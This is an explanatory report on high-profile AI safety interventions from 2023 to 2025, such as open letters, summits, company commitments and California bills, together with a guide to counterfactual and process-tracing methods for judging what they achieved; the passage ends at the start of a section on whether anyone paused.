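# What high-profile AI safety interventions of 2023 to 2025 achieved, and how to tell

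## The interventions and the question asked of them

Between 2023 and 2025, campaigners, governments and AI companies made public attempts to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Scientists and executives signed open letters. Heads of government met at summits and set up institutes to test AI models. Companies made promises, first to the White House and later at a summit in Seoul. A California state senator introduced a second safety bill after the governor vetoed his first. Each of these was an intervention, meaning a datable act intended to reduce AI risk. Some later developments look like results of these interventions. For example, companies publish policies on dangerous capabilities, and government staff test some new models before their public release. It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway.

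### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The sequence starts with ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December and about 100 million monthly users by the end of January, according to ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram took two and a half years. Most earlier AI systems did one job, such as recommending videos or playing Go, whereas ChatGPT would attempt almost any task a user could describe. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, calls ChatGPT's arrival a watershed, after which rules that covered only particular uses of AI began to look insufficient.

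The first intervention came shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. Its 31,810 signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

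On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the second letter, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not call for a specific action or name anyone who should act. According to the preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, the aim was to open up discussion of risks that people found difficult to raise. The letter made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems, along with the prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader of Meta had signed.

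On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments it had requested from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first, according to the text in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), was to test AI systems for security before release, both internally and externally, with independent experts doing part of the work. The external part is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the public can use it. A company's own checks before launch, however careful, are not pre-deployment testing in this sense. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, took on the commitments in September.

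On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). Among other things, it directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety-test results to the federal government. On 1 and 2 November, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that advanced AI could do serious and even catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments, without China, met leading developers and backed outside testing of new models before and after release, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to test advanced models and study their risks. The United States set up a counterpart at about the same time,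 which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

Both the order and the summit concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines these as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and whose capabilities match or exceed those of today's most advanced models, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. Biden's order instead used a fixed number. Until officials settled on something better, it applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which no existing model had reached. A fixed number is far easier to enforce, but it measures the computation used to train a model and only indirectly what the model can do, a weakness that came up again in California.

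### From Seoul to SB 53

At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies, from the large American developers to Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it will keep its models below them, and sets out in advance what happens when a model reaches one. If no safeguard brings the risk back under the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. Twenty-seven nations made a looser commitment to work towards shared risk thresholds, according to the UK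 government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to switch them off and to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

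Government policy changed direction in early 2025. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, his first day back in office, according to the US Code notes on Counsel Stack. A further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), made American "dominance" in AI the national policy and told officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that obstructed the new policy. France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February and renamed it the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes a gathering about adoption and investment, with safety confined mostly to the side events. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign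 international AI declaration*. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents it as a law that protects the public and supports innovation. The law requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report severe incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. It made California the first US state with transparency requirements specific to AI companies, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

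### One shock, many possible causes

The extinction statement, the White House commitments and Biden's order all came in the thirty-two weeks between the pause letter and the opening of the Bletchley summit. Some of these five events may well have prompted the next, but their timing doesn't establish that. All five followed the release of ChatGPT and then of GPT-4, and two consequences of the same event will occur close together whether or not either influenced the other.

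The pause letter's signatories wanted governments to track "large pools of computational capability", and seven months later Biden ordered companies to report large computing clusters to the federal government. The letter may not have caused the order, because the idea that computing power should be watched was circulating before anybody signed. The letter itself quotes an earlier OpenAI statement suggesting that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. White House staff could have got the idea from many other people.

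Britain shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a March 2023 policy paper, the government said it was too early for specific rules on models like ChatGPT. By November it had hosted a global summit and opened a testing institute backed by £100 million. Ritchie and colleagues describe many possible causes of the change. A Conservative MP cited the pause letter in Parliament. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in May, the month they signed the extinction statement, and argued that Britain could lead a summit. A House of Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in London in 2018, though on the ethics of AI rather than its catastrophic risks. The £100 million was originally for a taskforce meant mainly to promote national capability and growth, and ministers turned it towards safety only in June. Sunak had strong ties to Silicon Valley and wanted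 a global role for Britain, so he might have held the Bletchley summit without the pause letter or the extinction statement. ChatGPT doesn't explain all government action on AI either, since the European Commission published plans for AI rules in 2020 and Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China the month before ChatGPT came out.

The order of events weakens some claims about what these interventions caused. The White House was already drafting its executive order in July 2023, so the idea cannot have come from the Bletchley summit, although the summit's planned date may have served as a deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted safety frameworks before the Seoul meeting, so the meeting deserves little credit for the existence of those three frameworks unless the companies wrote them in anticipation of it.

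The interventions may also have hindered each other. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he cited the US AI Safety Institute's guidance as an example of the evidence-based work he preferred, so one attempt to make AI safer was used as an argument against another. The veto message doesn't show whether the guidance influenced his decision, because governors can leave out some of their reasons and include ones that aren't real.

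Judging these interventions therefore requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention if everything else had begun the same. Any attribution, meaning a claim that an outcome happened wholly or partly because of an intervention, depends on that comparison, but nobody can observe the counterfactual directly.

### Two readings of the same record

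What these interventions achieved matters most to people deciding where money and effort go next. SB 1047 shows how widely reasonable views of the same event can differ.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that ChatGPT opened a policy window, a limited period when an issue has political attention and new policy is easier to pass, and that safety advocates used it badly. In Leicht's view, SB 1047 failed, and the opposition that organised against it will assemble faster next time. Warnings about dangers that had not yet arrived made advocates less credible. The testing institutes, by contrast, built expertise with little political damage. Leicht doubts that the early push made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely, partly because moderate harms from AI would have drawn attention to the problem anyway. Leicht therefore recommends funding and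 protecting institutions now and delaying the fight over binding rules until the risks are easier to see, but concedes that the argument is weaker for anyone who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly and without warning.

That was in December 2024. Nine months later, the same senator and governor gave California its law, and the events now support a nearly opposite reading. Newsom had written in his veto message that SB 1047 "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. He had also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and had promised to work with the legislature on another approach. On this reading, the vetoed bill was an opening bid that made a disclosure law look moderate, and advocates with money to spend should fund the next bill that proposes more than will be enacted.

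The order of events fits the second reading somewhat better than the first, since Leicht's essay gives little reason to expect a safety law in California so soon. This support is weak, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, well short of the comprehensive legislation Leicht had in mind, and because a governor who already accepted the case for safety protocols might have signed a transparency law in 2024 if somebody had sent him one. A donor choosing between funding staff for a testing institute and funding a campaign for the next ambitious bill would want to know whether California would have a law like SB 53 today if Wiener had never written SB 1047.

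## How to test a claim that an intervention had an effect

Nobody can observe what would have happened in California in 2024 and 2025 without SB 1047. Historians of revolutions and evaluators of aid programmes face the same problem, and they have developed ways to reason about a single case. An investigator states the claim exactly, identifies the kind of outcome it concerns, lists the other things that could have produced that outcome, and then looks for the evidence that would be expected under each explanation.

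In an invented example, a hundred scientists publish a letter in March asking their government to make AI developers register every large training run (the long computation that produces a model). In October, the government issues a rule requiring this. The organisers say their letter led to the rule.

### Stating the claim

A claim is hard to test until somebody describes its counterfactual. López and Bowers (2023), in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing*, give the example of the French Revolution. The claim that publishing the tax accounts in 1781 helped to launch it is also a claim about a France in which nobody published them.

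The counterfactual for the letter is a world that differs only in that the letter was not published in March. The scientists still hold the same views and know the same ministers. Some of them would have spent the spring writing newspaper articles or giving evidence to committees, and another group might have published its own letter in May. Comparing the actual outcome with a country where nobody worries about AI would wrongly credit the letter with the effect of every other warning the government heard.

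The claim also needs a named outcome and a date. "The letter influenced AI policy" has neither, so it's hard to imagine what evidence would count against it. A more testable version is "Without the letter, the government would have had no registration rule by the end of the following year."

The organisers might mean that without the letter, the rule would never have come, would have come later, or would have taken another form. Each claim needs different evidence, and the effects differ in value. If officials already planned a rule for the following April, the letter brought registration forward by six months. That could matter a great deal if somebody trained a dangerous model in those months, and very little otherwise. If officials had planned a rule that covered only the very largest runs, the letter extended registration to smaller ones.

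Often the most defensible claim is that an intervention changed the probability of an outcome. Suppose the chance of a rule by the end of the following year was 40% without the letter and 60% with it. The letter then added 20 percentage points. If the letter never prevented a rule that would otherwise have been made, there is about a one in three chance that a rule made after the letter happened because of it (20 divided by 60). The organisers could therefore have raised the odds substantially and still probably be wrong to say that they caused the rule.

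The corresponding idea for conduct is additionality, which means whatever a party does that it would not have done without the intervention. For example, a developer might register five training runs under the new rule when it already planned to announce three of them. Its additional conduct is registering the other two, plus providing any information the official form requires that its announcements would have left out.

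### A ladder of outcomes

"Effect" can mean anything from a week of headlines to a lower chance of catastrophe. The ladder below sorts outcomes by how close they come to reducing that chance, which is what safety advocates ultimately care about.

| Rung | Outcome in the invented case | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Newspapers mention training runs twice as often | Article counts, search data, parliamentary questions |
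| Opinion | More voters favour registration | Polls that repeat the same wording |
| Official words | A minister endorses registration in a speech | Transcripts, earlier drafts |
| Institutions and laws | The government issues the rule and staffs an office | Legal texts, budgets, consultation papers |
| Company conduct | A developer changes or cancels a risky run | Mostly private documents, staff accounts, some outside tests |
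| Actual risk | A serious accident becomes less likely | Nothing direct |

Evidence becomes scarcer as the claimed effect moves from publicity towards reduced risk. Newspaper articles and parliamentary debates are public, but companies seldom publish the plans they dropped. Nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen, so any estimate of the effect on risk depends on a model of how the risk arises. The intervention's influence also weakens along the way. *Contribution Analysis* (ILAC, 2008), a guide by the evaluator John Mayne for people who run agricultural research programmes, separates results that a programme controls directly, those it influences through direct contact, and those it influences only indirectly, where other factors weigh more. The scientists control the text of their letter and may influence an adviser who reads it, but their influence on an engineer at a company abroad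 passes through several other people's decisions.

Each uncertain step lowers the chance that an intervention reduced risk. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the letter produced the rule, a 50% chance that the rule, if it did, changed how companies train models, and a 30% chance that this change, if it happened, made an accident less likely. The chance that the letter reduced risk by this route is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%. Strong evidence of an effect at one step therefore doesn't establish an effect at a later one. Some interventions also skip steps, since a company may change its practice before any law exists, and those routes need separate estimates.

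### Rival explanations

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise against testing a claim against its bare denial, which for the organisers' claim would be that the letter did not cause the rule. Their reason is that a claim can be false in too many ways for anyone to say what evidence to expect if it is false. In their example, a murder suspect's glove turns up at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the other is a bitter former spouse who might have planted it.

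A useful list of rival explanations for the registration rule would include at least that officials had already decided on a register, that an allied government asked for one, and that large developers wanted one because it would burden smaller competitors. If an investigator can't say what one of these explanations would look like from inside the ministry, they haven't described it well enough.

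More than one explanation can be true. The *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with distinguishing mutually exclusive explanations from those that coincide, agree or contain one another. For example, the letter may have strengthened officials who already wanted a register. Fairfield and Charman handle this by rewriting the overlapping causes as a list of mutually exclusive mixtures: mostly the letter, both about equally, or mostly the officials. That makes the arithmetic possible, but "mostly" then needs a definition, and they admit that this can be difficult.

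In AI policy, the political moment is a strong rival explanation for an apparent effect. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. In his account, three streams run through government largely independently of each other: problems that people want solved, proposals that experts have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. During a policy window, people called policy entrepreneurs can join the three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe these entrepreneurs as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda.

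On this theory, the same letter might achieve nothing in a quiet year and a great deal in the month after the release of a startling new model. The organisers can then say that they had a proposal ready at the right time. But any other group with a proposal ready that month might have got a similar rule, so the counterfactual has to include those groups, which weakens the organisers' claim to have had an effect.

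Later research gives reasons for caution about using the window as an explanation. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, cites Thomas Birkland's finding that a crisis or accident doesn't necessarily open a window. Whether it does depends largely on whether organised groups are ready to use the window and whether the causes and harms of the event are clear. Other scholars whom Signé discusses distinguish an agenda window, in which an issue gets a hearing, from a decision window, in which a government adopts something. A letter might decide whether an issue gets a hearing but have no effect on adoption, which depends on coalition partners and people with vetoes. Schiff (2024) found that public attention on social media led attention in the US Congress for the economic side of AI. It didn't for AI's ethical implications. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, which doesn't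 quite match the study's categories, a jump in public concern is fairly weak evidence of political influence.

Explanations based on policy windows can also be circular. DeLeo and colleagues report a complaint that scholars who use the framework share its vocabulary but not its definitions. An analyst who infers from a law's passage that a window was open can't then use the window to explain why the law passed. The analyst needs evidence of an open window that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the number of parliamentary questions about AI before anyone proposed a register.

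### Testing the links

Process tracing tests a causal claim by looking for the evidence that each link between cause and outcome should have left. Evaluators have to write down the links before they start looking. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* asks them to explain how particular activities produce a particular contribution, rather than just draw an arrow from "letter" to "rule". In the invented case, the chain might be that an adviser read the letter and raised it with the minister, the minister told officials to draft a register, and the cabinet approved the draft. Diaries, emails and dated drafts could confirm or refute each link.

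Clues differ in what they can prove. In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted them into four types of test, which Andrew Bennett, David Collier and others built on.

A straw in the wind is evidence whose presence or absence shifts belief slightly. For example, the minister might use the phrase "training run" in an interview for the first time a week after the letter. This is a little more likely if the letter reached the minister than if it didn't, but the phrase was also in the newspapers, so the minister could have picked it up there.

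A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible, though passing doesn't establish the claim. If the letter gave officials the idea of a register, no ministry draft from January should already contain one. Finding such a draft would almost rule out that claim, though the letter might still have brought the rule forward or made it stricter. The absence of such a draft would support the claim only modestly, since officials could have got the idea in April from somebody else.

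Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim if it is found, but its absence barely weakens the claim. For example, an email from the minister's office in April might tell officials to start on a register "now that the scientists have asked for one". Few offices write such things down, so an investigator who finds no such email learns little.

A doubly decisive test provides strong evidence for a claim if the claim passes and strong evidence against it if the claim fails. Suppose the ministry keeps a complete log of every proposal, with its origin and the reason for adopting it. The organisers are almost certainly right if the entry for the register shows that officials rejected the idea in February for lack of support and revived it because of the letter, and almost certainly wrong if it gives an allied government's request as the reason. Such records are rare in politics, so investigators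 more often have to combine weaker clues.

Even a complete chain of evidence from letter to rule doesn't show that the rule would not have existed without the letter. The April email shows how the rule came about, but an ally's request could have been due in June and could have produced the same rule by October. When several causes are each enough for the outcome (overdetermination), the letter can have led to the rule and still have had no counterfactual effect. An investigator therefore has to trace the rival routes too, including those that stopped short because the letter took effect first.

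### Putting numbers on a clue

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a claim. The calculation uses the prior, which is the probability given to the claim before seeing the evidence, and the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

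Take the claim that the rule would not exist without the letter, and a prior of 30%, close to the one in three worked out above. An investigator then finds that the rule copies an unusual numerical threshold from the letter. She thinks the chance of finding this is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, since officials working independently would probably have picked another number. Her new belief is

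(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72%.

Suppose she had instead found a speech in which the minister praised the letter while introducing the rule. If the claim is true, the chance of such a speech is, say, 0.9. If the claim is false, the chance is still perhaps 0.7, because a minister who had wanted the register all along would also be glad to quote a hundred scientists. The new belief is 0.27 ÷ 0.76, or about 36%. The speech is more striking than the copied threshold but much weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 compared with 6.

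The same arithmetic describes the four tests. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each row starts from the 30% prior.

| Test | Chance of the clue if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the clue turns up | Belief if a proper search fails to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.5 | 0.4 | 35% | 26% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 90% | 26% |
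| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 95% | 2% |

The last column applies only if the investigator could search the places where the clue would be. If the ministry refuses to release its emails, their absence from her file means almost nothing.

Fairfield and Charman consider the four names unnecessary, because clues differ by degree and any cut-off is arbitrary. They prefer to measure a clue's strength in decibels, as for sound, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The copied threshold scores about 8 decibels and the minister's speech about 1. They follow the statistician I. J. Good, who thought one decibel was about the smallest change in belief that anyone can reliably judge. Fairfield and Charman suggest around 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, for evidence that clearly decides between two explanations. Bennett's example of a smoking gun, with probabilities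 of 0.2 and 0.05, scores only 6. The names are still useful for planning a search, because an investigator can use them to work out which missing evidence would matter.

One of Fairfield and Charman's rules, on testimony, matters a good deal for open letters and summits, which people write about so much. When an organiser says that a letter caused a regulation, the evidence is that the organiser said so. The investigator has to ask how likely the organiser would be to say it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. An organiser with a donor to please would probably say it either way, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the statement is weak evidence. The same statement from an official who disliked the letter would be much stronger evidence.

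The other rule is to judge each piece of evidence in light of what has already been counted. If two newspapers independently report that the letter prompted the rule, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 6, the combined ratio is 36, which raises a 30% prior to 94%. If the second reporter merely rewrote the first report, the second report adds nothing, and the belief should stay at the 72% justified by the first. Articles about a famous event often share a handful of sources, so even a large number of them can contain very little evidence.

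### How far to trust the numbers

Reasonable people will choose different priors. With a prior of 10% instead of 30%, the copied threshold raises the probability to 40%. With a prior of 50%, it raises the probability to 86%. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving every explanation the same prior, trying several priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can apply their own priors.

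The likelihoods are a bigger worry. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, imagine a scholar with twelve observations about the collapse of a democracy, nine favouring the scholar's explanation and three favouring a rival. The scholar gives each ordinary observation a ratio of 5 to 1 and a secret memo 50 to 1. Together, these ratios favour the explanation by 156,250 to 1. A colleague who agrees about the direction of every observation, but rates the ordinary ones at 1.5 to 1 and the memo at 2 to 1, gets about 15 to 1. With even priors, the scholar is almost certain of the explanation and the colleague is about 94% sure. Zaks raises this kind of objection in *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), a critique of the Bayesian approach, and in later work. As López and colleagues summarise it, a researcher's sense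 of how strong the evidence is can easily inflate confidence in a favoured theory.

They propose counting clues instead of rating their strength. They assume that the investigator draws her clues from a larger pool, most of which favours the correct explanation, and they calculate how probable her count would be under each explanation. They compare the two probabilities as a ratio, first treating both explanations alike and then making the assumptions most favourable to the rival. They would accept an explanation if the first ratio is at least 20 and the second is above 1. A count of nine to three just passes, with ratios of roughly 21 and 2.7. A count of eight to four gives about 6.5 and 1.1, so it fails the first threshold.

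Counting observations is a useful check on an overconfident investigator, but it works poorly on its own for AI policy. By default it gives a minister's polite remark the same weight as an internal memo, and press coverage can supply as many favourable "observations" as an investigator wants. The likelihoods are better used to find out where people disagree. If two investigators disagree about whether officials would have picked the same threshold by chance, they can check which thresholds other governments were considering.

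### What statistics can add

An interrupted time series compares how a measure changed before a date with how it changed afterwards. If members of parliament asked about ten questions on AI each week before the pause letter of March 2023, and the number was rising slowly, the investigator extends that trend past March and treats it as the counterfactual. A sudden jump to 25 questions would then be a sign of an effect. The method needs many measurements on both sides of the date and no other shock at about the same time. Attention to AI is easy to measure weekly, but other shocks are hard to avoid. The pause letter, for instance, came out in the same month as GPT-4.

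Comparison cases can help separate an intervention's effect from shocks that everyone shares. If a neighbouring country with similar politics was exposed to the same new models but not to the letter, the difference between the two countries' later policies gives some indication of the letter's effect. When no single neighbour is similar enough, researchers can build a "synthetic" one, a weighted mix of countries whose past followed the same course. This method suits local interventions, such as a state bill, better than a letter reported worldwide, because the intervention must not have reached the comparison cases. Companies are also hard to compare, because only a handful build frontier models and most of them faced the same letters and summits.

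In a survey experiment, a researcher shows the letter to a random half of the respondents and then asks everyone the same questions. Because the split is random, any systematic difference between the halves' answers is due to the letter. The half that didn't see the letter provides the counterfactual, which researchers have to infer in the other designs here. But the experiment measures the opinions of people who have just read a text on a screen, some of whom may have met its argument before. The result is weak evidence of how the letter would affect a minister, and no evidence of whether anyone would have seen it in ordinary life.

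All of these methods depend on repetition, and a summit or a veto happens once. López and Bowers recall an experiment in which the statistician Ronald Fisher tested a colleague who said she could taste whether the milk had gone into a cup before the tea. Fisher prepared eight cups in random order and asked her to find the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser would pick the right four only 1.4% of the time. Fisher could calculate that figure because he had randomised the cups, but governments don't decide at random whether to hold a summit.

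López and Bowers try to build a substitute for use in a single case. If two interviews both support the claim that the letter had an effect, they imagine an urn holding those two pieces of evidence and three unseen ones that fit the rival explanation, just enough to give the rival a majority. Only one of the ten possible pairs consists of the two favourable interviews, so this result would turn up at most 10% of the time if the rival explanation were true. That is more informative than reporting only that two people said the letter had an effect. The calculation still assumes that the investigator was as likely to meet unfavourable witnesses as favourable ones, which is not true when the organisers supply the list of people to interview. López and Bowers add a way to test how much bias of this kind the result could withstand.

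### Contribution analysis

Some evaluators ask a more modest question. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) proposes that evaluators give up measuring an intervention's net effect on a policy change and instead establish whether a clearly defined process took place. Befani and her colleagues tried this on a campaign in Uganda, where a network of groups had suggested that the national wildlife authority raise a fee. The authority did raise it, but in IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation*, an interview about the study, an evaluator explains that the process was more complex than the authority simply acting on the network's suggestion.

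The best-known method of this kind is Mayne's contribution analysis. Mayne would accept that a programme contributed to a result if four conditions hold: there was a sound account beforehand of why the programme should work, its staff carried out the planned activities, the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator examined other influences and either found them minor or acknowledged their share. The evaluator sets out the question, writes down the theory and its risks, and gathers the existing evidence. The evaluator then writes an account of the programme's contribution, challenges it, looks for new evidence where it is weakest, and revises it, repeating the cycle as needed.

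To apply this to the letter, the organisers would have to explain why ministers respond to scientists and check whether this minister did. Mayne would also have them ask early whether the programme is large enough to plausibly make an important contribution. That question suits a training scheme better than advocacy, where a single page can change a close decision and an expensive campaign can achieve nothing.

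The evidence must go further up the results chain when less is already known about whether the early steps lead to the later ones. Mayne notes that in a vaccination programme it can be enough to confirm that people received their injections, because earlier programmes have shown that vaccination produces immunity. There is no comparable evidence that registering training runs prevents accidents, so confirming that the office opened and the forms arrived is much weaker evidence that a register worked.

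Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a consultancy's guide to evaluating advocacy, warns that contribution analysis doesn't suit questions about return on investment or attempts to establish attribution, and works better for describing the roles that different actors played. This limit matters to donors because ten organisations could each correctly show that they contributed to the registration rule without showing whether it would have been adopted if one of them had not taken part. Dividing the credit requires another method, such as Shapley values, which average a party's effect over every order in which the parties could have joined.

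Process tracing can strengthen a contribution story, but it still doesn't show how large the effect was. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, combine the two to increase confidence that an intervention had an impact, not to measure that impact. Raimondo, in *Process Tracing*, recommends the method for learning how and why an intervention worked rather than how much impact it produced. Someone choosing between two grants also needs to know the size of the effect, so the investigator has to return to the counterfactual and estimate a rough range for how much later or weaker the outcome would have been without the intervention.

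### Common errors

One event following another does not show that the first caused the second. Dates are more useful for ruling out a claimed effect than for confirming one. In a year when governments announce something about AI every few weeks, a letter published on any date will soon be followed by an announcement.

Choosing cases by their success causes the same problem but is harder to notice. Suppose campaigners publish forty letters in two years, and a government happens to adopt a relevant rule within six months of four of them. Someone who studies only those four will find that a rule followed every letter. The other thirty-six are harder to find because letters that ministers ignored get less attention later. People still discuss some interventions partly because something followed them, which is a reason to start with a lower prior for letters in general than the famous examples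 suggest.

Campaigners also change the goal afterwards, often sincerely. If the government had answered the scientists with an advisory committee and no register, the organisers might have said that the point was always to start a conversation. An investigator should still record an unplanned benefit, but as a new claim that needs a stiffer test, because somebody picked it after seeing the results. If twenty things might improve in the year after a letter, and each has a one-in-ten chance of improving anyway, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. Investigators can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would count as evidence. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes a method called contribution tracing, illustrated with a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, which gives evaluators explicit criteria for collecting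 data and is meant to reduce confirmation bias.

The usual error in evaluating pledges is to mistake compliance for additionality, the change that the pledge caused. A company that promises to let outsiders test its next five models, and does so, has complied fully. But if it had already signed contracts for four of those tests, the pledge added only one. A pledge has a larger effect on a company that breaks its promise of ten tests by carrying out only four, if it would otherwise have done none. Companies that help draft their own commitments have an incentive to promise what they already do, so full compliance may mean that the pledge required very little. To measure additionality, an investigator needs to know what each company was planning just before it signed.

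## The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

The pause letter is easier to assess than most AI safety interventions because it specified who should act, what they should do and for what minimum period. It failed to bring about a pause, since no leading laboratory announced one and no government imposed one. The organisers claim that the letter started a public and political debate about AI risk. This is harder to judge because the letter's effect is difficult to separate from that of two other events. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and a month later Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known scientists, left Google to warn about AI.

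### What the signatories asked for

The letter called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and if it could not be arranged quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

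The Future of Life Institute added a list of policies for governments, including new regulators, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. The list is long enough that almost any later AI policy matches something on it, so a match is weak evidence that the list influenced the policy.

The letter didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so a rival lab could not have known for certain whether its next run counted.

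Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first heard of it when the Institute invited them to sign. By 31 March the Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign.

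The early leak also makes the date uncertain. The letter is dated 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by his institute, Mila, gives 29 March as the day he signed. The New York Times and the Guardian covered the letter that same day. A comparison of news coverage before and after the letter should use the later date, because using the earlier one would count a week of excitement about GPT-4 as an effect of the letter.

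The organisers wrote in the FAQs that their "central hope" was for the racing companies to pause and agree on how to proceed more safely. They thought the companies would privately welcome this but felt competitive pressure to continue. They also wrote that the wider policies would take longer than six months and that the letter could help build the political will for them. So they probably had this political goal before the pause failed, rather than inventing it afterwards as an excuse. However, the Institute described the FAQs as a live document that it would keep updating, so it could have added the goal later.

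### Whether anyone paused

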